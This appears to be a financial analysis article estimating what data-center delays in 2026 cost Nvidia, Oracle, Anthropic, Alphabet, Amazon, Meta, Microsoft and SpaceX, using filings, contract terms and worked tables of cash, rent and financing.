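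But Nvidia also has large bills coming. Its supply commitments, which are mostly promises to buy parts and manufacturing capacity, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion and a gross margin of 71 to 72% next quarter, so its cost of goods sold should be about $37 billion. At that pace the commitments equal more than two and a half years of costs, though sales growth would use them up sooner. If customers postponed deliveries because their sites weren't ready, Nvidia would still have to buy the parts, and its cash would be tied up in inventory, another current asset.

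Nvidia has also made commitments to its customers. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, which implies about $150 billion to customers. These presumably include its backing for neoclouds' debts and agreements to rent capacity that others don't use. Nvidia is unlikely to have to pay the full amount, but the payments would tend to fall due at the same time, in a bad year for AI, when its own sales would be falling.

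Nvidia's customer mix adds to the risk because many buyers other than the hyperscalers have weaker credit. Sales of data center products to these other buyers, including neoclouds, nearly tripled from a year earlier to $47.5 billion in the quarter, compared with $60.1 billion for the hyperscalers. Nvidia may be trying to control this risk. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*, a report claimed that Nvidia had told cloud providers to lease its chips only to customers it approved. Nvidia denied pausing the initiative.

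### Abilene, Shackelford and New Mexico

Oracle's three best-known sites are at different stages, and a delay would cost a different amount at each.

Abilene is nearly complete, and OpenAI has already trained a leading model there. Oracle has presumably bought almost all the chips and is collecting rent on the finished buildings, so a delay in the last part would cost it relatively little.

Shackelford County, also in Texas, is the next gigawatt-scale campus. Oracle said on November 20 that the site had all its permits and that the "handover" of Vera Rubin racks in its data halls was on track for the coming weeks. It did not say who was handing them to whom. If the supplier is handing them to Oracle, as Faisal interprets it, Oracle is about to owe a lot of money and has months of installation and testing ahead. If Oracle is handing them to OpenAI, the first rent payment is close.

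On that reading, Shackelford is entering the period when a delay costs the most. Having a permit doesn't mean the site has electricity, and Oracle didn't mention the site's power or cooling. If the power came three months after the chips, Oracle would be about $2.4 billion short, like the late owner in the 1 GW example. The racks will probably arrive in batches, which would limit the damage from a problem that Oracle notices early.

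The New Mexico site is far behind both. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues list its April 2026 "force majeure" delay among the delays they predicted. A force majeure clause excuses a company from its contractual obligations when something outside its control prevents it from meeting them. A developer that can use the clause generally owes no compensation for being late, so Oracle would bear the loss itself unless its contract with the customer excuses it too.

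SemiAnalysis now expects the New Mexico site to open in 2029. This much longer delay may require less new cash than a short one at Shackelford, because Oracle has known about it long enough to order chips later or send them to another campus, though it still loses the revenue. If SemiAnalysis is right, the site can't contribute to the 10 GW that Oracle promised by the end of fiscal 2028, in May 2028. Either Oracle left the site out of its October forecast or it expects the site to open sooner than SemiAnalysis does.

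### What "fully funded" covers

Investors worried mainly that Oracle has much less revenue than Microsoft or Amazon and that it relies heavily on OpenAI, which loses money, according to Dunya News' *Oracle expects free cash flow to turn positive in fiscal 2028* (2026). Oracle's shares had fallen by about a third in 2026 before its investor day. They rose 10.7% that day, but the November sell-off soon wiped out the gain.

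On Friday, November 20, the shares fell another 8.5%. One minute after the market closed, Oracle posted that it had secured "all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI". It said vendor financing was in place and further talks with vendors were only "additional options". It also said any media reports to the contrary would be wrong. Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, notes that Oracle didn't say which reports it meant. The shares rose by as much as 3.3% in after-hours trading.

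The claim is believable if the sites open roughly on schedule. Oracle had raised the $20 billion, at a better price than it could have got by then, and its operations were bringing in far more cash than a year before. But Oracle is fully funded only if its plan holds, and the plan depends on suppliers giving credit, customers paying early or bringing their own chips, and rent from data centers that don't exist yet.

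Oracle also depends on OpenAI, whose $300 billion commitment would be about 45% of the $664 billion in contracted future revenue that Oracle reported in September. Once all the capacity is open, OpenAI would owe Oracle around $60 billion a year. A delay would spare OpenAI some of those payments for a while, but it would also leave OpenAI with less computing power to sell. Oracle can't raise enough money to protect itself if OpenAI becomes unable to pay, because Oracle would be left with the chips and the leases.

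A delay is more manageable. Oracle pays a quarterly dividend of $0.50 a share, or about $1.5 billion. Suspending it until May 2028 would cover about $9 billion of the $15 billion that a three-month slip could cost by then. Shareholders would strongly object, and at the investor day Oracle named both dividends and its investment-grade rating as priorities. But if a slip used up its margin, Oracle would have to choose between the dividend, the rating and its promise to raise no more money.

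## Anthropic: the customer that rents its computing power

When CoreWeave or Oracle waits for electricity, its customer waits too, but usually hasn't paid for any chips. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-documented customer of this kind. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). CoreWeave spent that much every five days in the third quarter. Because Anthropic's suppliers carry most of the construction in progress, a delay mainly causes Anthropic to lose sales or pay more for substitute capacity.

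### What a late site costs the tenant

Suppose Anthropic rents the 1 GW site from the earlier example for $12 billion a year, or $3 billion for three months, and the site opens three months late. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had about $1.72 in sales for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure. At that rate, the delay would cost it $5.2 billion in sales. The table leaves out all other costs and uses two of the short-contract prices from the earlier example, $27 billion and $40 billion a year per gigawatt.

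| Three months, in $ billion | Rent | Sales | Cash compared with an on-time site |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site opens on time | 3.0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Late, no rent due, no substitute | 0 | 0 | −2.2 |
| Late, substitute at the one-year price | 6.8 | 5.2 | −3.8 |
| Late, substitute at the highest three- to six-month price | 10.0 | 5.2 | −7.0 |
| Late, rent due anyway, no substitute | 3.0 | 0 | −5.2 |

The $1.72 average, which makes going without look cheaper than renting elsewhere, is misleading here because Anthropic uses most of its computing power for research, and research brings in no money right away. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that serving customers cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, when revenue was $16.3 billion. Each dollar spent on serving customers therefore brought in almost $7. If Anthropic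 used the whole site to serve customers and had enough of them waiting, it would earn about $20 billion in three months, and $10 billion for a substitute would be a good deal.

Anthropic could also move chips from research to serving customers, which would sustain sales for a while but delay its next model. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* thought Anthropic had a limited cushion. Once that ran out, it would have to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer computing power elsewhere.

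### Why Anthropic made an operating loss

Anthropic published its third-quarter results on November 2 in an amendment to its prospectus, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Most of the figures below come from *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The computing costs come from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

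| $ billion | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| All operating expenses | 10.6 | 17.5 |
| Operating profit | 0.974 | −0.567 |

Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to computing power bought under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. If computing had taken the same share of revenue as in the second quarter, Anthropic would have spent about $1.7 billion less on it. Some of that difference may come from extra research rather than higher prices.

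Anthropic also cited $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have reported a profit of about $1.4 billion instead of an operating loss, so the short-term contracts reduced its margin but were not enough on their own to cause the loss.

To explain its shortage, Anthropic wrote that it has consistently operated where "customer demand exceeds available compute", and that it has underestimated its needs in the past. Its short-term contracts may therefore not be evidence of late data centers. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic arranges computing power 12 to 18 months before the capacity is available. It would therefore have ordered capacity for the third quarter of 2026 between January and September 2025, when its revenue was at most about $1.4 billion a quarter. Revenue then grew twelvefold, so Anthropic could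 easily have run short even if every supplier had delivered on time.

Delays could still keep Anthropic in those short-term contracts for longer. It expects to replace them with cheaper long-term capacity as its new sites open, and it would keep paying the higher price for each month the sites are late.

Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on Nvidia-based capacity from SpaceX, with terms running into 2029 (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). It expects the cost to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, when all the capacity should be available. If Anthropic planned to replace all of this with capacity at half the price, a three-month delay would cost it an extra $4.7 billion or so.

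After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic would be unwise to give notice before its replacement site works, since a three-month delay would use up the whole notice period. But if it waits, it may pay for both sites for a while. SpaceX could also cancel, perhaps when Anthropic's other sites are late and substitutes are most expensive. The delays Musk warned about could therefore make Anthropic, one of his largest customers, more dependent on him.

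### Who pays when capacity is late

Anthropic's contracts divide the cost of a delay in different ways. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | If capacity is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | The minimum stands, with some adjustments and exceptions |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | The minimum stands, with some adjustments and exceptions |
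| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Anthropic can cancel the undelivered part |
| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | Into 2029 | Monthly fees rise as capacity arrives |
| Google and others, for Google's TPU chips | 125 to 150 (estimate) | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Payments depend on delivery |

Under the contracts that charge for delivered capacity, a delay means the supplier loses the rent and Anthropic loses the use of the chips. Microsoft's contract also lets Anthropic cancel. That right is less useful when capacity is scarce, because canceling a late site doesn't get Anthropic capacity any sooner, but it should help Anthropic negotiate.

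Minimums work differently, because Anthropic has to pay the shortfall if it spends less than it promised Google or Amazon. Some of its long-term agreements are **take-or-pay** contracts, which make the customer pay for agreed capacity even if it doesn't use it. This protects the supplier against weak demand, but it wouldn't normally let the supplier charge for a data center it has failed to open. Late delivery may well be one of the exceptions that Zinner mentions. Press coverage tends to overlook the difference between unused and undelivered capacity, and to present the minimums as money Anthropic owes whatever happens.

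The length of the contracts also reduces the effect of a delay. Google's minimum averages $1.4 billion a month over 88 months. If Google delivered everything three months late and the minimum covered the whole term, Anthropic would need to spend about 3.5% more per month in the remaining 85 months to reach it. A company that keeps running short of computing power would have little trouble using that much more. A minimum that applied to each year separately would be much harder to meet.

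Prepaying would expose Anthropic to a delay more than any of these contracts, as it does CoreWeave's customers.

Late capacity can also delay Anthropic's financing. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more in steps of $5 billion, each available once Anthropic meets a milestone for computing capacity. Google's offer of up to $20 billion depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, which late sites could reduce. Anthropic says it has exceeded those targets in the past.

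### Taking on more of the owner's risk

Anthropic is moving closer to the position of a company that owns its computing power. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and places them in dedicated data centers that other companies build and operate. Forlini reports rent of $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest, or about $2.1 billion a month. As with SpaceX's leased chips, rent may come due before the data center has power. If rent on all the chips began three months before they could run, Anthropic would pay about $6.3 billion while they sat idle.

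Anthropic has reduced this risk by committing to buildings first and ordering chips later. In the 1 GW example, that would leave only a third of the cost exposed to a delay. The plan works as long as Anthropic can still get chips quickly when a building is nearly ready. The scarcity Chollet expected would push it to order them earlier.

Some of Anthropic's power and data center agreements last 20 years, include take-or-pay terms, and require it to cover fuel costs without a cap. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of another data center company's power contract. It could have to pay cash under these commitments even if it has no working chips at the site.

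Broadcom, which leases equipment to Anthropic, offers up to $42 billion of vendor financing specifically for Anthropic's rent. At $2.1 billion a month, the full amount would cover about 20 months.

### What the $23.3 billion loss leaves out

Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, about 41 times its operating loss. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) attributes $21.9 billion of this loss to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments.

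Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that converts into 10 million shares, when each share is worth $100. If the share price rises to $150, those shares are worth $1.5 billion, so the company records a liability of about $1.5 billion and a charge of about $500 million as an expense. When the note converts, the company issues new shares, so it needs no extra cash. Existing shareholders bear the cost, because they then own a smaller part of the company.

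A larger loss of this kind therefore means the company has become more valuable. Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026, while its cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

The net loss also excludes payments Anthropic will owe later. A lease that hasn't started adds nothing to the quarter's expenses, even if it will cost billions of dollars a year from 2028. The payment schedule and the cash balance are much better measures of how much cash Anthropic will need.

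### Cash against the bills for 2027

The November 2 amendment put Anthropic's commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Another amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports. The newer schedule looks like this:

| Period | Due, $ billion | Average per month, $ billion |
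|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 5.9 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 9.8 |
| Later, nearly all from 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 2.5 |

The schedule doesn't give a figure for calendar 2027, but about $76 billion falls due that year if payments rise steadily, or about $82 billion if they jump to the higher average in October. Not all of the $900.9 billion is firm, since $213.8 billion in the earlier amendment came from agreements that Anthropic or the supplier could end, or that had conditions to meet before they began. But the total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic would pay only as capacity arrives.

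On September 30 Anthropic had $95.6 billion of cash and $36.3 billion of short-term investments, plus $14.8 billion of unused credit. It then sold shares to the public for the first time. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had received about $91.6 billion from the offering and $26.0 billion from a separate sale to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. Adding those sums to the September cash and investments gives $249.5 billion, before fees and whatever the business earned or spent between the two dates. That is at least three times the payments due in 2027, not counting the unused credit or any revenue.

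The $26.0 billion came from companies that supply AI chips or computing power, so Anthropic will spend some of it buying from them. Even without it, Anthropic would have had more than enough cash for 2027.

The offering also shows that at least one AI company could raise a very large sum in a falling market. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. The final price was $83, although the S&P 500 had already been falling for several days.

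Anthropic has so much cash that the most expensive case in the 1 GW table, $7 billion, would use less than 3% of it. Weak demand is a bigger danger. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from business customers who pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little notice. In June it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue. Anthropic warned investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

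That warning seems too strong for the period through 2030. In the third quarter Anthropic had about $12.3 billion left for computing after its other costs, excluding stock-based pay and the donation charges. With no growth, that would add up to about $210 billion over the 17 quarters to the end of 2030. Together with the $249.5 billion, it would just cover the $451.6 billion due by then, but taxes, interest and the payments that depend on delivery would turn the small surplus into a shortfall. If revenue fell by 20% and stayed there, with other costs unchanged, Anthropic would be about $50 billion short. In that case a late site would help, as long as Anthropic owed nothing until it opened.

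The day after Anthropic announced that it had collected $117.6 billion, Musk asked where the industry's money would come from. Under contracts that charge only for delivered capacity, Anthropic keeps its cash while the owner of a late site looks for bridge funding. Anthropic might prepay to help the owner if it would otherwise lose the site.

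## Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft: paying from their own cash

Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Google (owned by Alphabet), Amazon and Microsoft. These companies rarely need bridge funding when a data center opens late, because advertising, online shopping and office software bring in tens of billions of dollars every quarter. Meta also pays for its data centers with advertising money, but it uses most of them itself.

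Until recently these companies could build as much as they wanted and still have cash left over. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh calculates in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) that the four companies and Oracle raised their combined capital spending from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. He expects them to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed the cash from their operations for the first time.

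### Who still has cash left over

The Alphabet figures below come from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), and Amazon's come from *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (Newsroom America, 2026). Meta's come from *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (Xinhua, 2026) and *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026), and Microsoft's come from 凤凰网. Amazon's row covers a full year, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

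| $ billion | Period | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | July to September 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Amazon | October 2025 to September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |
| Meta | July to September 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | July to September 2026 | More than it paid for equipment | 45.2, including leases | Positive |

Amazon spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter, according to 华尔街见闻, which brings the four companies' total for the quarter to about $207 billion. If everything they bought took three months longer to enter service, they would have another $207 billion of idle assets. If Musk meant idle equipment, these four companies could account for his "hundreds of billions" by themselves. At the rents in the 1 GW example, the delay would reduce their receipts, after running costs, by only about $11 billion for each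 quarter's purchases, or $44 billion over a year. These figures are somewhat too high because Amazon's spending also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

Alphabet is a rare case in which working capital, in the accounting sense, had a large effect on cash flow. Its operating income rose 30% from a year earlier, but cash from operations fell 13%. Unpaid customer bills, taxes, inventory and similar items used $17.4 billion of cash. Without these items, free cash flow would have been about $8.4 billion instead of minus $9.1 billion.

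Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026. The company gave no reason, but it now sells complete systems of its own AI chips, called TPUs, and would normally count undelivered systems as inventory. Customers whose buildings aren't ready may not want delivery yet, so their delays could start to tie up Alphabet's cash too.

Meta's free cash flow was $10.6 billion a year earlier and still positive, at $0.8 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. Meta reported over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*), enough to cover a shortfall like the third quarter's every quarter for almost ten years. A legal settlement may soon cost it more than a late data center would. Meta recorded a $9.9 billion charge for a settlement over teenagers' mental health, but it probably hasn't paid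 most of that yet, because its cash from operations was slightly higher than in the previous quarter. By comparison, if everything Meta bought in the third quarter started work three months late, it would miss about $1.9 billion of receipts after running costs, assuming it rented out the capacity at the price in the 1 GW example.

### A late site can make profit look better

Depreciation and some of the interest don't reduce profit until a site opens, so a delay postpones these expenses as well as the revenue, and the expenses can be larger than the revenue.

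The table uses the earlier 1 GW site, which costs $45 billion, all borrowed at 8%. It compares the first three months of service at a site that opens on time with the same three months at a site still waiting for electricity. As at the first invented company, the chips last five years and everything else lasts twenty-five.

| Three months, in $ billion | Open on time | Waiting for power |
|---|---|---|
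| Rent | 3.00 | 0 |
| Running costs | −0.60 | 0 |
| Depreciation | −1.65 | 0 |
| Interest subtracted from profit | −0.90 | 0 |
| **Profit before tax** | **−0.15** | **0** |
| Cash after paying interest | 1.50 | −0.90 |

The owner whose site is late reports a higher profit for the quarter but has $2.4 billion less cash. It has added the $0.9 billion of interest to the site's cost, so it will recognize that expense later, through years of higher depreciation.

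This result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the chips last six years instead of five, the on-time owner makes a profit of $0.1 billion and the late site no longer looks better. A company that paid with its own cash would owe no interest, so it would earn $0.75 billion if the site opened on time and nothing if it opened late. Even then, the delay would reduce profit by less than a third as much as it reduced cash.

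The distortion is much larger if the company uses the 1 GW site for research. Training models brings in no rent, so opening on time would reduce profit by $2.25 billion a quarter before interest. A delay postpones that whole expense. Investors who look only at earnings might mistake the delay for good cost control, even though the company has spent $45 billion and has no new model to sell.

Even without delays, the depreciation that reduces a company's profit can grow much more slowly than its cash spending. Alphabet's capital spending rose 114% from a year earlier, but its depreciation rose only 49%, to $8.4 billion. Most of that difference is normal for a company that has just doubled its spending.

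### What construction in progress can reveal

Idle equipment should first appear under "construction in progress". But the balance sheet in an earnings release usually combines unfinished sites and working data centers in one line for property and equipment, so investors have to look for the breakdown in the notes to the full filings.

Construction in progress also includes work that is on schedule. Alphabet spends about $17 billion a month, so if everything it buys takes the planned six months to enter service, it will have more than $100 billion of construction in progress without any delays. If it then doubles its spending, the balance will eventually double too. The balance can include offices and warehouses, but it usually leaves out buildings that an outside developer is constructing for the company to lease.

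As with CoreWeave, the balance is more useful when expressed in months of spending. If Alphabet's balance grew from six months to nine, its equipment would probably be waiting longer, unless the company had shifted toward larger campuses that take longer to build.

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers took the capacity almost as fast. This is good evidence that finished capacity doesn't sit empty, but it doesn't show how many chips Amazon has paid for and can't install yet.

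Jassy's figure of one chip every 14 seconds allows a rough check on Amazon's spending. It amounts to nearly 570,000 chips a quarter, about as many as a 1 GW site holds if they are all Nvidia Blackwells. That site would cost $45 billion, leaving about $31 billion of Amazon's third-quarter spending. The remainder is probably larger, because many of the chips are Amazon's own, which are cheaper. Ordinary servers, warehouses, robots and satellites account for some of it, but Amazon must also be paying for a lot of data center capacity that isn't open yet. It is impossible to tell from these numbers how much of that capacity is late.

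### Microsoft's chips and buildings

Microsoft has already had the problem Musk described. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, discussed it in late 2025 on a podcast with Brad Gerstner, the investor who later doubted SemiAnalysis's forecast. Nadella said Microsoft was now short of finished buildings close to power rather than chips, so chips could end up in inventory with nowhere to plug them in.

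A year later, Microsoft was spending much more on chips and less on buildings. 凤凰网 reports that about 75% of its capital spending in the September 2026 quarter went to short-lived assets, mainly processors and GPUs, compared with half in the same quarter a year earlier. Total spending rose 30%, so spending on short-lived assets roughly doubled, from $17 billion to $34 billion, while spending on everything else fell by about a third, from $17 billion to $11 billion.

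凤凰网 interprets this as a preference for equipment that can quickly earn revenue. That makes sense if the buildings Microsoft lacked in 2025 are now ready to fill. But a company that doubles its spending on chips while cutting spending on buildings could run short of buildings again.

Some of the fall is probably due to accounting. Microsoft's capital spending includes finance leases, which it records in full when the lease begins but pays for over many years. If a developer hands over a building late, Microsoft reports less capital spending that quarter but saves little cash at first. Finance leases did make up a smaller share of the total, which was $5.5 billion below analysts' forecasts. In the same month, Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late.

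Microsoft was therefore still waiting for buildings in October 2026, mostly ones that others were supposed to finish. Whether it also has chips sitting unused depends on whether it could postpone their delivery or install them elsewhere. It has a much better chance of doing so than a neocloud with three sites, because it has sites in many places.

Microsoft also has the cash to wait. It beat expectations for cash flow, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening financial divide between it and rivals that increasingly depend on capital markets. But Microsoft's cash payments for equipment grew faster than its total capital spending, partly because it pays for some goods well after it receives them. A rush of deliveries can therefore leave cash flow looking healthy in one quarter and reduce it in the next.

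### How long could they keep paying?

If every new site opens three months late, no new capacity opens for three months, and then openings resume at the planned pace. How long could each company keep buying equipment during that gap without borrowing or selling shares?

The table assumes that existing businesses keep bringing in the same amount of cash and that the companies suspend dividends, buybacks and acquisitions. One column keeps capital spending at the pace in the earlier table. The other raises it by 50%, slightly less than the increase TrendForce expects for the largest cloud companies in 2027.

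| Cash shortfall, $ billion a month | Spending at the recent pace | Spending 50% higher |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 3.0 | 11.6 |
| Amazon | 3.5 | 12.3 |
| Meta | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| Microsoft | None | At most about 7.5 |

The Microsoft estimate assumes free cash flow only just above zero, so the actual shortfall should be smaller. Microsoft also forecasts spending $170 billion for the fiscal year, slightly less than four times what it spent in the September quarter. Unless it changes that plan, it could probably get through a delay of several months without using its reserves.

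Meta and Alphabet could both continue for years at the recent pace, but the higher pace is a better test. At that pace, Meta's $82 billion would last a little over 12 months. Alphabet's net cash (cash and securities minus debt) was about $142 billion at the end of June, which would also last about 12 months. Neither company would want to spend all of its cash, so six to nine months is more realistic.

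The higher pace is plausible. To meet its 2026 plan, Alphabet needs to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, up to 42% more than in the third. Amazon's third-quarter spending was already 44% above its twelve-month average, and the company expects to spend significantly more in 2027. If Amazon had $100 billion to draw on, the money would last more than two years at the average pace but only eight months at the higher one. Holiday sales usually bring Amazon extra cash at the end of the year, which would help for a while.

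All four could therefore cover the cost of the few months' delay that Musk described. Most of the shortfall in the table comes from buying more equipment and would exist without any delay. The delay itself costs much less. Amazon's cloud business, for example, has annual sales of $184 billion and expects them to grow by at least 40% in 2027. If all that growth came three months late, Amazon would lose about $18 billion of sales over a year, or about a tenth of its annual cash from operations.

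In practice, Alphabet and Meta don't plan to run down their reserves. Alphabet bought back no shares in the third quarter, unlike a year earlier, so it can't save more cash by cutting buybacks. It also sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, together over four times its cash shortfall for the quarter. Meta plans to create non-voting shares in January 2027, which would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. It told shareholders in a filing that it may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026). Meta's shortfall is just $2.1 billion a quarter, so it would need hundreds of billions only if it expected to spend far more than it does now.

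Contracts limit how quickly these companies can cut orders to save cash during a long delay. Alphabet's quarterly filing shows $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, which include electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Alphabet has committed another $130.5 billion to data center and energy leases that haven't started.

Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment, and it must cover some of those companies' bills if the tenants don't pay. The guarantees are very unlikely to all come due at once, but if they did, they would use more than two-thirds of Alphabet's June net cash. If delays and nervous lenders bankrupted several neoclouds, Alphabet could have to start paying on some of the guarantees when its own new sites were probably late as well.

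## SpaceX's loan and who could still borrow in late 2026

On October 25, 2026, four weeks before he warned about cash, Musk announced that SpaceX had closed $40 billion of debt to buy GPUs. *Elon Musk says SpaceX has raised $40bn in debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reproduces the post, in which Musk also wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers. He said SpaceX was different because it has an investment-grade credit rating and earns money from rocket launches and Starlink, its satellite internet service.

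It was premature to call the deal "closed". SpaceX had signed only a binding commitment letter the day before, according to secwatch.observer's *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity* (2026). It signed the actual agreement on December 1, and by then some of the terms had become tougher.

### What SpaceX signed

The formal borrower is a trust managed by an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo, not SpaceX. The trust uses the money to buy Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and related equipment, then leases them to SpaceX for about five years, after which SpaceX can buy them for a nominal sum. BlackRock, Goldman Sachs Asset Management and accounts that KKR advises made the anchor commitments, according to Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026). Miller (2026) reports in *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players*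 that the previous record was a $36 billion deal in the summer to lease chips to Anthropic with Broadcom's backing.

Early press reports said the financing would consist of about $10 billion of bank loans and $30 billion of investment-grade debt. By the time Apollo and Goldman Sachs announced the price on November 20, the total had grown to about $44 billion, including $32 billion of bonds. The remaining $12 billion, roughly, is presumably bank loans and subordinated debt, which is repaid only after the other debt.

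The October terms below come from secwatch.observer and from *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026). The December terms come from *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026).

| | October | December |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | About $40 billion | Up to $51.3 billion |
| SpaceX pays before each purchase | Nothing | 15%, or up to $7.7 billion |
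| Financed | About $40 billion | About $43.6 billion |
| Principal repaid each quarter | One-twentieth | One-nineteenth |
| Interest rate | 7.75% to 8.3% expected | 8.28% on average, fixed |

The interest rate barely changed between October and December, even though stocks fell sharply during one week in between. Lenders seem to have protected themselves with the 15% payment instead of a higher rate, though SpaceX may also have offered the payment to get more equipment.

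SpaceX's rate was already high. The largest group of bonds, about $25.2 billion, yielded 8.259%, while the average US investment-grade bond yielded about 5.95% that day, according to 财联社's *华尔街官宣迄今最大GPU租赁融资，就算是SpaceX也得支付“AI溢价”* (2026). On $43.6 billion, the difference costs SpaceX about $1 billion in the first year. Davis Hebert of the research firm CreditSights said some of his clients doubted the new deal because the price of SpaceX's earlier unsecured bonds had fallen sharply after their sale. Chips are also unfamiliar collateral for many bond investors. Lenders reportedly tried to stop SpaceX from sending the chips into space, where they would be hard to repossess.

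Musk said most of the debt was callable, so SpaceX can repay it early. *Elon Musk predicts neocloud shakeout as credit for AI infrastructure dries up* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Musk expects to do this, but Stanciuc describes only the right to repay early. Under the December lease, SpaceX would have to pay the outstanding balance plus a make-whole amount, which compensates lenders for the interest they would lose. If rates fell, that payment could offset much of what SpaceX saved by refinancing.

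The structure is also meant to keep the trust's borrowing off SpaceX's balance sheet and protect the company's credit rating. But SpaceX must pay the rent whatever happens, under a "hell-or-high-water" clause. Under accounting rules, a company must normally record this kind of lease as a liability, so investors should probably treat it as SpaceX's own debt.

### What a late data center would cost SpaceX

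Musk expects the chips in the first half of 2027. At the $30 billion per gigawatt used in the 1 GW example, $51.3 billion buys enough chips for about 1.7 GW, as much as SpaceX had installed by the end of September 2026. SpaceX had another 3.6 GW under construction in early November, so it should have room for the chips if enough of those sites open by spring. It hasn't said which sites will receive them.

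This lease covers only about an eighth of the roughly 13 GW that SpaceX plans to add in 2027. At the same price, chips for the rest would cost roughly $340 billion. Customers, suppliers or SpaceX's own cash may cover some of that, and SpaceX may build less than it plans. Otherwise, it will have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars.

SpaceX owes rent once the chips arrive, so a late power connection is expensive. Suppose all the equipment arrives on one day and SpaceX pays rent quarterly in advance, as the October terms required. The first payment is about $3.2 billion ($2.3 billion of principal and $0.9 billion of interest). If installation and testing take two months, SpaceX pays $10.9 billion, including the 15% due upfront, before the chips bring in any revenue. If the power is three months late, a second rent payment comes due before the chips start running, raising the total to $14.0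 billion.

As in the 1 GW example, the cost of the delay is the missed receipts, about $4.1 billion at the long-contract price or $10.6 billion at the one-year GB300 contract price. If the chips themselves came late, the upfront payment and the rent would also come later.

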